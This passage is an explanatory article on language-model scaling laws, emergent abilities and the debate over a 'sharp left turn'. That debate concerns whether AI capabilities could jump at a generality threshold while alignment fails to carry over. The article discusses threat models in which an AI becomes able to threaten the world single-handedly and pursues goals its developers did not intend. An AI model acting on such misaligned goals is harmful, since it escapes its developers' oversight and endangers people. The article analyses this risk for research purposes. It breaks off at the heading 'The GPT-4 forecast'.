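# Scaling curves, emergent abilities and the question of a generality threshold in AI

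## The claim that general ability arrives at a threshold

A generality threshold is a supposed level of scale or ability past which an AI system's gains spread suddenly to many unrelated domains, including ones that nobody trained it for. Some AI safety researchers expect future systems to cross such a threshold. They reason by analogy with humans and chimpanzees. People do physics, law and plumbing with brains that evolved for none of these, and chimpanzees do none of them. Other researchers expect general ability to build up gradually, as they think it has so far. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers have trained them at many sizes and run the same tests on each.

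### How developers train and measure language models

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they feed the network an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The network predicts how the text continues, and when it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the prediction closer to the right answer. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

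The measure of success in pre-training is the loss. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To compute the loss, researchers take the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that really came next, take its negative natural logarithm, and average over all $n$ tokens of a test text:

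$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave each of them equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. *How scaling changes model behavior*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, offers a more intuitive reading. When converted to bits (one nat is 1.44 bits), the loss is the number of yes-no questions needed to settle on each token. The equal-probability model would need between fifteen and sixteen.

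Scale is the size of a training run, measured in parameters, training tokens, or compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues relate the three with an estimate of roughly six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 300 billion tokens of text.

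Loss is averaged over all kinds of text, so it does not show whether a model can do algebra. Researchers test specific abilities like this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. MMLU, for example, is a well-known multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random will get about 25% right. A score near this chance level is not evidence of ability. When the model has to write out the answer, as in three-digit addition, the chance level is close to zero.

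A scaling curve plots performance, measured as loss or a benchmark score, against scale, usually with each step on the horizontal axis multiplying the compute by ten. Every point is a separate model. Loss tends to fall steadily as scale increases, but a benchmark score may stay at chance level over several steps and then climb. Wei and colleagues call an ability with the second kind of curve emergent. One family of models can produce both curves, and much of the argument about thresholds is over which better reflects how ability grows.

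### The sharp left turn

The sharpest form of the threshold claim is in Nate Soares's June 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Sharp Left Turn*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the term as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains but its earlier alignment properties do not. Alignment here means that the system pursues what its developers want.

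Soares guesses that some team will eventually have an AI whose abilities generalize so far beyond its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. He does not think anyone will need to train it for its most impressive feats. Natural selection never selected humans for building rockets, but they reached the Moon using a general ability to think, and he expects the AI's best work to come about in the same way.

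Soares argues that such an ability would be general because good thinking is an attractor, a state that many starting points lead to. Training an AI on video games, simulated worlds or moral dilemmas would favour some of the same habits, namely forming accurate beliefs and using them well. Soares thinks a simple logical structure underlies these habits, much as a few laws of arithmetic underlie any number of separate facts about bags of apples on a table. In his view, a system that has absorbed enough of this structure can apply it to new problems, and it need not absorb much. He thinks humans are not especially lawful thinkers in absolute terms, yet going slightly beyond chimpanzees was enough for them to reshape the planet.

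He sees no comparable attractor for goals, so he expects alignment to fail just as abilities increase sharply. Scaling data are relevant to the claim about abilities but hardly at all to the claim about goals.

The idea comes from human evolution. Soares argues that natural selection worked continuously, yet the arrival of humans abruptly changed the trend in what animals can do, including how fast they can fly and how much cargo they can carry. Quintin Pope replies in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that this happened for reasons specific to evolution, which would make it a poor guide to what a training run will do.

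The sharp left turn, as Soares describes it, happens when an AI gains "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous". Readers often confuse this with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one again. Soares says in a note to the post that he does not mean this. Recursive self-improvement would be one way to take the turn, but humans outstrip the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. On his account, an ordinary training run could cross the threshold without any AI doing AI research, so the scaling record is a fair place to look for it.

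Soares also says what might change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, as could seeing AIs pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he cannot specify those thresholds in advance and only hopes to recognise them. A full superintelligence that arrived without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He concedes that he expects most of the advance evidence to be evidence people have already seen, so those who doubt him now will probably go on doubting. His view is also hard to test because the post names no scale or test score at which the turn should come. The absence of a sharp left turn so far therefore counts against his view only to the extent that there was reason to expect one by now.

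### Smooth trends and hidden thresholds

Soares returned to the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page of its online supplement is titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, and their answer is "Probably". They accept that AI progress looks incremental, citing measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AIs can complete, which had risen roughly exponentially for several years. But they argue that this doesn't rule out a threshold, because a quantity can rise smoothly while its effects change abruptly, as happens with the number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a lump of uranium.

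They also doubt that progress has been as smooth as it looks on the graphs. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the result shocked people even though researchers could afterwards draw a graph on which the underlying methods had been improving all along. Likewise, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, gave only a modest boost over its competitors on paper, yet AIs became far more useful in practice. This is a reasonable warning about choosing the vertical axis after the event, but public shock is also a poor measure of how fast an ability grew.

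Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where a threshold lies. The human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, so they suggest that a model three or four times larger than today's might be enough, or that AI might need a new design and another decade of science. The brain ratio alone does not show how much larger a model would have to be. The supplement gives 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2 and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That is about five quadruplings, and Yudkowsky and Soares judge that AIs have still not got "all the way".

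Proponents of a threshold suggest that so much growth might have so little visible effect because general ability may need several components, all of which must be good enough before the whole works. Long-term memory and the ability to keep learning after training are candidates for the missing components. A lab that supplied the last one would then see a large practical jump from a small change. This explanation is coherent but hard to test beforehand, because until the last component is in place the data would look much the same as if no threshold existed.

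Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not need a threshold, only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, at whatever speed. Thresholds matter because they would leave less warning. Rob Bensinger, their colleague at MIRI, makes the same point in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He agrees that nobody can be certain of fast or choppy progress, but thinks today's trends are unlikely to continue unchanged to superintelligence. In his experience, a trend line is useful for a few years, then something changes and a different line fits better.

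In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier doubts that its argument works without a discontinuity. If AI improves continuously, she argues, people will have intermediate systems to study and more than one chance to get alignment right, which undermines the book's certainty of disaster. In the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal on LessWrong, she adds that gradual progress does not guarantee safety and that she objects to the book's certainty. A commenter there replies that the AI in the book's fictional scenario gains no new kinds of ability, only more of those that earlier models had. This exchange shows that "discontinuity" is ambiguous, because a change of degree in an AI's abilities may also be a change of kind in what it can bring about.

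### The case for gradual arrival

The opposing reading begins with the loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along a power law, in which every doubling of scale cuts the loss by the same percentage, about 5% for parameters. They saw no sign of the trend breaking at the top of their range. Their tests on kinds of text absent from the training set, such as books and Wikipedia, bear more directly on generality. Loss on these texts fell roughly in step with loss on familiar text, staying a nearly constant distance above it, and did not drop suddenly at any model size.

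A Wikipedia article is fairly similar to the web pages those models trained on, but bioengineering is much further from them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that total loss may follow a smooth curve while individual tasks improve, level off or even get worse with scale. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't guarantee that abilities will improve smoothly. But this variation between tasks also fits poorly with the threshold view, which expects many of them to improve together.

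Gradualists have ordinary explanations for most of the jumps that do appear. One is that a test may give no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a model can get steadily better at every step of a problem and still score zero until it gets all the steps right. Wei and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it at best an incomplete explanation. A second explanation is that training methods change. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from making models larger. When a new model does far better than its predecessor at mathematics, its developers may simply have found a better way to train it for mathematics.

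Collier adds that Yudkowsky once predicted AIs would pass almost at once from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but that they have spent years in between. The longer trends had not obviously broken by the spring of 2026 either. The Windows on Theory blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) describes continued exponential improvement on METR's measure and others, with a possible recent upward bend that is hard to make out. The post explains the bend by saying that developers had begun to use AI to speed up AI development, which would be a feedback loop and not the kind of threshold that Soares described in 2022.

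Gradualists need not expect slow progress. The philosopher William MacAskill, to whom Bensinger was replying, expects AI to make three to five years' worth of progress in one year once it fully automates its own research, and he puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10 to 20%. He is counting on a series of intermediate systems. People would align or control an AI somewhat below human level, use its help with the next one, and continue from there. A generality threshold would eliminate those intermediate systems, or make the jumps between them so large that lessons from one would not carry over to the next.

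The two sides thus agree about most of the curves but disagree about what the curves can fail to show. The record of language models can settle a narrower question, which is whether these models gained abilities suddenly and in many unrelated domains at once, or task by task at a pace that researchers could have forecast from smaller models.

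## What a generality threshold would look like in scaling data

Ordinary causes can produce something similar to a simultaneous jump in many unrelated domains, so it helps to work out beforehand what a generality threshold should look like in the data. Five signs follow from Soares's claim in *A central AI alignment problem* and from the objections to it. First, new abilities should appear in many domains at about the same scale. Second, the jumps should remain after a switch to graded scoring. Third, the gains should extend to tasks the model wasn't trained for. Fourth, the faster rate of improvement should last. Fifth, a single change inside the network should account for all of this. This list is a synthesis that neither Soares nor his critics have offered as a test, and either side might reject parts of it.

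### A toy model

Suppose a family of models differs only in training compute and is tested on ten tasks from unrelated fields, with difficulties from 1 to 10. A model solves a task when its ability at least matches the task's difficulty. Ability starts at zero and rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in compute. Progress is therefore gradual, with one more task solved at each tenfold increase, even though each task goes straight from failed to solved.

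Now suppose ability grows by five units per tenfold increase in scale once it reaches 4. The two cases look the same for the first four tenfold increases. During the fifth, ability rises from 4 to 9, and tasks 5 to 9 all become solvable.

| Tenfold increases in compute | Ability at a steady rate | Tasks solved | Ability with a threshold at 4 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
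| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 10 |

A researcher with only the first four models could not tell whether a threshold lay ahead. Proponents of a threshold think AI developers may be in this position now.

She can also misread the data after the jump. Within the fifth tenfold increase in compute, the tasks still fall one at a time, each needing about 1.6 times the compute of the one before ($10^{1/5}$), so with enough model sizes she would see a series of closely spaced steps instead of a jump. She also never observes ability or difficulty directly, only which models solve which tasks. If ability had risen steadily all along, but the ten tasks happened to have difficulties 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2, the same models would have solved the same tasks. She therefore cannot distinguish a threshold from an unlucky choice of tasks with one set of scores,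 which is why the other signs matter.

### The five signs and what can imitate them

If one general ability underlies many skills, then scores in fields with little in common, such as law and chess, should rise above chance at about the same scale. A jump on a single task is weak evidence of such an ability, because irregular curves are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) revisits an earlier study of how benchmark performance follows from pre-training and reports predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Many of the other tasks show emergence, or inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. A task with a predictable trend in one experimental setup can show no trend in another.

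With so many irregular curves, some will jump together by luck. If ten unrelated tasks each jump once, at random, in one of the five gaps between six successive model sizes, at least four will jump in the same gap 57% of the time. More model sizes make such coincidences rarer, but developers often train only a few.

A shared answer format can produce the same pattern more systematically. MMLU, for example, asks for an option letter in every subject. A small model might know some history and chemistry but be unable to match what it knows to an option letter. When a slightly larger model learns to do this, its scores rise in every subject at once, even though it has learned only one exam skill. Asking the same questions in a different format would reveal this.

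A real threshold should produce a jump on continuous metrics as well as all-or-nothing ones. An all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) recounts an example from language models adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy, which requires the whole answer to be right, jumps abruptly, while edit distance, which counts how many characters would need changing, improves smoothly.

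Windows on Theory also describes grokking, where a small network learning modular division masters its training problems, stays at chance on new ones for a long time, and then climbs fairly sharply to perfect accuracy. This is good evidence that a network can start to generalize abruptly. But grokking happens during a single training run, whereas a scaling curve compares finished models of different sizes, so it does not show that ability will jump with scale.

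Graded scores can mislead too. A probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, so it flattens at both ends even when whatever drives it improves steadily. If the odds of a right answer multiply by 49 with every tenfold increase in compute, the probability of a right answer can go from 2% to 50% to 98% over three models. A developer who trained only the smallest and largest models, a hundredfold apart in compute, would see the ability appear suddenly. Widely spaced model sizes can therefore make steady improvement look like a threshold even when the metric is continuous. Training models of intermediate sizes addresses this problem.

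**Transfer to untrained tasks** is the sign closest to Soares's argument from evolution. A model past the threshold should improve at tasks that neither its training text nor its developers prepared it for, and by more than the earlier trend would predict.

A model's score on a supposedly novel test can rise without any transfer, which can look like a generality threshold. This usually happens because the model's training covered the test material. Developers may have given it thousands of similar problems during post-training, or the questions and answers may have been in the pre-training text. Researchers can guard against this by keeping test questions private or by writing them after training ends. It is harder to define an untrained task for a model that has read much of the internet, because it has seen something related to almost any question a person would think to ask.

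A generality threshold would produce a lasting rise in the rate of gain. Humans kept advancing faster than other animals after their first leap. In the toy model, the rate after the threshold stays at five units per tenfold increase in scale. This distinguishes the two worlds, which had the same results on the first ten tasks. If the researcher adds harder tasks, with difficulties 11, 12 and so on, the model past a threshold will keep solving five per tenfold increase. The steadily improving model will go back to solving one, because it has already finished its cluster of similar tasks.

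A new training method can look much like a generality threshold. If developers find a better way to train for reasoning, their next model will beat the trend in several domains at once. Often this raises the curve once without changing its slope. But if the new method has a lot of room to scale, progress could stay unusually fast for several generations without any threshold. The recent shift towards post-training makes this a serious possible explanation for any jump after 2024. If scores are plotted against date, growth in spending will also steepen the curve.

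A later LessWrong post treats the sharp left turn as a specific claim about dynamics inside the system, and complains that readers often take it to be just the observation that capabilities generalize further than alignment. If this interpretation is right, the best evidence would be a change in the network's internal workings that explains the jumps in every domain. Researchers can test a candidate by switching off the component involved and seeing which abilities are lost.

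A component that many tasks share may still do something narrow. If a model had a mechanism for reading the option letters in multiple-choice questions, switching it off would lower its scores in all 57 subjects of MMLU, but that mechanism would not be the core of intelligence. Induction heads, which help a model continue patterns in its input, are a more interesting case because they form suddenly and help with many tasks. A shared component would support the threshold view only if it did something like reasoning, and researchers would need some idea of what that looks like inside a network.

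These ordinary causes can occur together, so a jump that shows several of the signs is not necessarily strong evidence. A new training method could produce most of the signs at once. It could raise scores in many fields in a single release, whatever metric is used, and continue to raise them for years. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from families of models that differ only in size, although the most impressive jumps have mostly occurred outside such families.

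### What average loss can hide

Gradualists rely heavily on loss because its curves are so smooth. But many important abilities affect very few tokens, so they hardly move the average. Suppose that a model suddenly acquires an ability that matters for 1 token in 10,000, and that on those tokens its loss falls by 2 nats. This is a large change: it multiplies the probability of the right token by about 7.4, for example from 10% to 74%. The mean loss falls by

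$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 2 = 0.0002 \text{ nats}.$$

Kaplan and colleagues found that each doubling of parameters cuts the loss by 5%, which is 0.1 nats for a model with a loss of 2 nats. That is 500 times the reduction from the new ability. The ability would be invisible on the loss curve, but a user who needed it would notice it at once.

By the same arithmetic, if a hundred such abilities arrived together, each improving predictions on a different 1 in 10,000 tokens by 2 nats, mean loss would fall by 0.02 nats. That is a fifth of the gain from doubling the model, and a careful fit might detect it. If the threshold improved 1 token in 20 by 2 nats, loss would fall by 0.1 nats, as much as from doubling the model, and the change would be obvious. A smooth loss curve is therefore good evidence against a threshold that makes a model much better at predicting ordinary text, but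 weak evidence against one that would show up mainly in bioengineering or long mathematical proofs, which are nearer to the abilities Soares worries about.

According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, models trained on one body of text can appear to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order can reverse when researchers measure loss on different validation data. Some researchers also suggest that a smooth loss curve may be the sum of many small jumps.

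### The comparison with nuclear fission

Yudkowsky and Soares's uranium comparison gives a more general reason not to trust smooth curves. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the critical point is a neutron multiplication factor of one, and the physics of individual neutrons does not change there.

The supplement gives no figures for the size of the effect, but they are easy to calculate. If each neutron produces on average $k$ new ones, a starting population of $N_0$ becomes $N_0 k^n$ after $n$ generations. After 1,000 generations, a million neutrons would fall to about 43 if $k = 0.99$ and grow to about 21 billion if $k = 1.01$. A 2% difference in $k$ therefore changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million.

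The abruptness comes from repetition. After one generation the two populations are 990,000 and 1,010,000, which would not look unusual to a physicist. The comparison therefore applies to AI to the extent that something in AI compounds like this. One candidate in the supplement is AIs that build smarter AIs, but this is the recursive self-improvement that Soares sets aside. A threshold inside an ordinary training run would need some other loop, such as a system that can use its own new ideas to reach further ones.

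A second difference is that reactor physicists can measure the multiplication factor and know in advance that its critical value is one, while nobody has identified the corresponding quantity in a language model. Loss might be a proxy for that quantity, or the two might not be closely related. The fission example gives no reason to think that an AI's loss or benchmark scores are near a critical point, or that they have one.

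### How much a smooth record should count

If smooth progress is compatible with a threshold ahead, does it count for anything? A simple calculation with Bayes' rule shows that it does, by an amount that depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose that a researcher starts out thinking it 50% likely that a threshold exists. If there is one, she thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere within ten orders of magnitude of training compute, that is, ten successive tenfold increases. Developers then train models through the first six orders of magnitude and nobody sees a crossing. If there is no threshold, this outcome was certain. If there is one, it had a 40% chance, because four of the ten possible places are still ahead. Her new belief that a threshold exists is

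$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.29.$$

The smooth record has lowered her probability that a threshold exists from 50% to about 29%, which is a substantial change but far from a refutation. Someone who started at 90% would still be at 78%. Yet after six uneventful orders of magnitude, her probability that the threshold lies in the seventh, the next one up for developers, has risen from 5% to about 7%, so she is more worried about the next training run even though she is more confident that no threshold exists.

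The calculation assumes that researchers would have noticed a crossing, which is doubtful when the evidence consists of average loss and a few benchmarks. If they had only an even chance of noticing one, her belief would fall to 41%, and nearly half of that would be the probability that models have already crossed a threshold unnoticed.

Her conclusion also depends on where she expected the threshold to be. If she had been certain from the start that any threshold lay in the last four orders of magnitude, smooth scaling over the first six would have left her probability of a threshold at exactly 50%. People who think language models are missing some essential component are in roughly this position. They can accept the whole scaling record without changing their minds, but they cannot claim it as support.

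### What the two sides expect to observe

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's and Soares's outlook, gave perhaps the fullest defence of a generality threshold in a 2023 online post. He argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. His main analogy is Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any possible computation. Systems just short of it are qualitatively weaker than those that have it, yet surprisingly simple systems have it. Ruthenis thinks human understanding is universal in a similar sense. People can represent any mathematical object, group objects into larger ones, and reason about those in turn, as when they treat a mass of traders as a market. He says that limited memory slows people down, but that they could in principle understand any part of reality.

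He thinks language models lack this property and describes them as a vast tree of problem-solving modules. If a prompt assigns the value −1 to a variable with a nonsense name, the model can use that variable correctly because it has a ready-made slot for variables with any name. He thinks all its apparent learning works this way, only at higher levels of abstraction. The model fills slots in patterns built during training and cannot build new patterns. He therefore does not expect scaling up language models to reach general intelligence, although he admits that some of their outputs make him nervously check his assumptions. In the belief calculation, he puts the threshold outside the range of the scaling record.

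A commenter asked Ruthenis what he would expect to see if no sharp threshold existed. He answered that animals would have more varied minds and that people would generalize less well. Octopuses, for example, would often carry out successful plans that humans could not understand. In fact, people can work out why any animal does what it does, and he takes this as a sign that human thinking is fully general. His answer is about humans and animals, so no result from a scaling experiment could contradict it.

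The same commenter used the Turing analogy to argue that, because the bar for Turing completeness is extremely low, the bar for general intelligence may be low too, and some neural networks of the mid-1990s may already have cleared it. All progress since would then be gradual improvement beyond the threshold. The commenter also pointed to a long series of abilities, such as logic, planning, strategic games and language, that people once thought required a core of generality but that proved achievable piece by piece. Ruthenis replied that a Turing-complete part is not enough, because the system has to be universal in how it handles its own concepts, and this takes a critical mass of heuristics and knowledge. If it took less, he said, researchers would have achieved it last century with hand-written programs. The commenter thus places a possible threshold before the language-model era and Ruthenis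 places it after, so smooth progress during that era is consistent with both views.

Another commenter accepted that universality might be binary but doubted that anything would jump when a system achieved it. Underlying quantities, such as the complexity and generality of what the model has learned, could rise continuously through the critical point without any change of pace. Ruthenis expected the pace to change, because a system that can build new abstractions from its earlier ones no longer depends on outside feedback to improve. The commenter agreed that this would be a new feedback loop but saw no reason for it to be much stronger than existing ones, such as AI tools that help researchers build better AI. They disagreed about the rate of gain after the threshold, which could in principle be measured.

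A third reply offered a picture somewhere between the two, based on the geometric series $1 + r + r^2 + \dots$. Its total is 2 when $r$ is 0.5, 5 when $r$ is 0.8, 10 when $r$ is 0.9, and infinite when $r$ reaches 1. The commenter found it strange to score GPT-4 as zero on general intelligence, and in this picture a system below the threshold already has a good deal of it. The series also describes the fission example below its critical point. This version is more encouraging than Yudkowsky and Soares's because the curve gets visibly steeper as it nears the critical point. Researchers should get some warning from the scaling curves if a generality threshold is like this, but they may get none if it is more like Ruthenis's picture.

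Ruthenis believes that the internal change would come slightly before its visible signs. Humans had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they started a civilization, and a newly formed core of general intelligence might likewise have few resources and little influence over what the AI does. He compares the process to grokking, in which machinery builds up slowly and then comes together suddenly, so outside observers would see only the jump. He also fears that the gap might last no more than a few steps of a training run, since developers already give their models far more compute than a minimal general intelligence would need.

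The most practical proposal in the thread was to test transfer by removing everything about a scientific field, such as complexity theory, from a model's training data, then giving the model the problems that first motivated the field to see whether it can invent it. Ruthenis liked the idea but had already explained why the results would be hard to interpret. If the missing knowledge covers only a short period, a model might bridge the gap by interpolating between ideas it already has. If it covers everything from 1940 to 2020, most humans would fail too, and only a dangerously capable AI would pass. A suitable gap may exist in between, but he did not know how anyone would find it. His objection is fair, but it applies mainly to a single pass-or-fail test. Testing a series of models on a series of gaps would show whether the size of gap that models can bridge grows steadily or leaps, even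 if no single gap was the right size.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher less convinced of a threshold, argued with Yudkowsky over much the same ground in a 2021 online chat that Soares moderated. Ngo said he had once found the comparison with human evolution compelling, but after looking into the details he came to think that the human takeoff was partly due to a sharp shift in culture that AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky replied that complicated systems generally contain threshold functions alongside smooth ones, and look like a single smooth function only because we don't know the details. He said that culture or communication happened to be the threshold in human history, and that the right lesson is to expect some other strange threshold in the history of AI, which looks simple only because nobody knows it yet.

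Ngo argued against this on general grounds. Until AI can do everything, humans will do whatever it cannot, and this will smooth out its effects. He argued that early humans would also have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species. Yudkowsky largely accepted Ngo's argument as a description of the economy. He expected AI to have little impact on economic output until it is powerful enough to bypass human industry entirely. Smooth economic growth before then would fit both views, so it is not evidence for either over the other. Benchmarks are better evidence because they test a model without human help.

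Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to a test when they discussed science. Ngo argued that even people of well below average intelligence have the general ability that Yudkowsky denies to chimpanzees. If AI without that ability could outdo these people at research but never match the best scientists, its limits would have to fall in the oddly narrow gap between them. Yudkowsky suspected the limits would fall below even the least able people, which Ngo called a strong prediction. They did not agree on how to check it. Ngo suggested giving someone an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and that a fair comparison would have the person read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit. He thought GPT-3's fluency was no more relevant to science than a calculator's arithmetic.

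Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for the other side, in particular for Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic, who seemed to have predicted something like it. He was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not write correct scientific papers, and he largely expected the same of a GPT-5 that was simply a larger GPT-3. If AI did start to do real science within a few years, he would suspect that many shallow skills had added up to something deep, though he could not entirely rule out that very fast shallow thinking would be enough. An AI doing good science could therefore count as a threshold crossing on the first interpretation and as evidence against any threshold on the second. Telling them apart would require knowing whether the ability arrived together with abilities in other fields, and whether smaller models had been partway there. Success in mathematics would distinguish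 between them even less well, because Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics by shallow methods and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science.

A commenter on a later post by Soares asked him a more specific question, whether he would change his mind if researchers found smooth scaling laws for a good measure of in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The question is a good one because Soares expects an AI's most important abilities to come from learning within the system, as human technology came from culture and not from genes, and in-context learning is the closest thing language models have to this.

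Researchers have since found regularities of the kind the commenter had in mind. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as if it were updating its estimate of which task it faces with each new example, and derives a formula for how the model's predictions improve as the number of examples grows. The formula was as accurate as existing scaling laws on GPT-2 models of different sizes.

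This is mild evidence against a threshold in in-context learning, within the range that Arora and colleagues tested. GPT-2 is small by current standards, and their law mainly varies the number of examples, whereas the threshold claim is about what happens as models become larger or more capable. A more telling experiment would measure how much models of increasing size gain from the same examples, on tasks unlike anything in their training data. Smooth gains over several orders of magnitude in model size would lower the probability of a sharp left turn for anyone who expected it to arise from this kind of learning. They would not change the view of Ruthenis, who thinks the models are only filling in slots.

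## Loss curves that could be forecast, up to GPT-4

The best evidence that language models improve smoothly is that developers have predicted the loss of a very large model from much smaller ones. If loss dropped suddenly at some scale between the small models and the large one, these predictions would fail.

### The scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and ample training text follows

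$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Similar laws hold for training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Because the exponents are small, a hundred times more compute cuts the loss by only about 21%. The laws cover models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and the compute law spans eight orders of magnitude.

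The compute curve has one conspicuous lump, at about $10^{15}$ FLOP, where the networks go from one layer to two. A change in a network's design can therefore show up in the loss, at least at very small scale. Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of their fit.

They also knew the laws would eventually fail, because nobody can predict text perfectly and so the loss has to level off above zero. Their laws for compute and for data contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, so they expected a breakdown at or before that point. They thought this scale could be off by a factor of ten either way.

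Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training.

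The two groups disagreed about how to use additional compute. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and training it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's group said the recommendations differed partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

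Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. The researchers had correctly predicted from small models which of two large designs was better, and most abilities improved along with the loss. The result also shows that a moderate gain across many subjects at once is an ordinary result of better training, so breadth alone is weak evidence of a threshold.

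### A worked extrapolation

The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and found that the formula did not fit them. Rounding had distorted one exponent, and the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has a floor $E$ of 1.8172 nats, a parameter term with $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$, and a data term with $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

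With these values, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows three models with that ratio, each using a hundred times the compute of the one before.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |
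| 100 billion | 2 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.96 |

The first two models are within the range of the original experiments, and the third is an extrapolation. Each step removes about 56% of the remaining distance to the floor of 1.82 nats, so the improvement shrinks from 0.40 nats to 0.18.

Small errors in the fit matter when extrapolating this far. The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published give 1.91 for the third model, a difference of about 0.04 nats. That is twice what the loss would fall if a hundred of the rare abilities described earlier, each affecting one token in 10,000, arrived together, so their arrival could not be distinguished from forecast error. The choice of formula matters more. A power law without a floor, starting from 2.53 with Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent, gives about 1.60 for the third model, which is below the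 floor in the corrected fit. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw some curvature in their results, so projections from their smallest models disagreed with projections from their largest.

### The GPT-4 forecast

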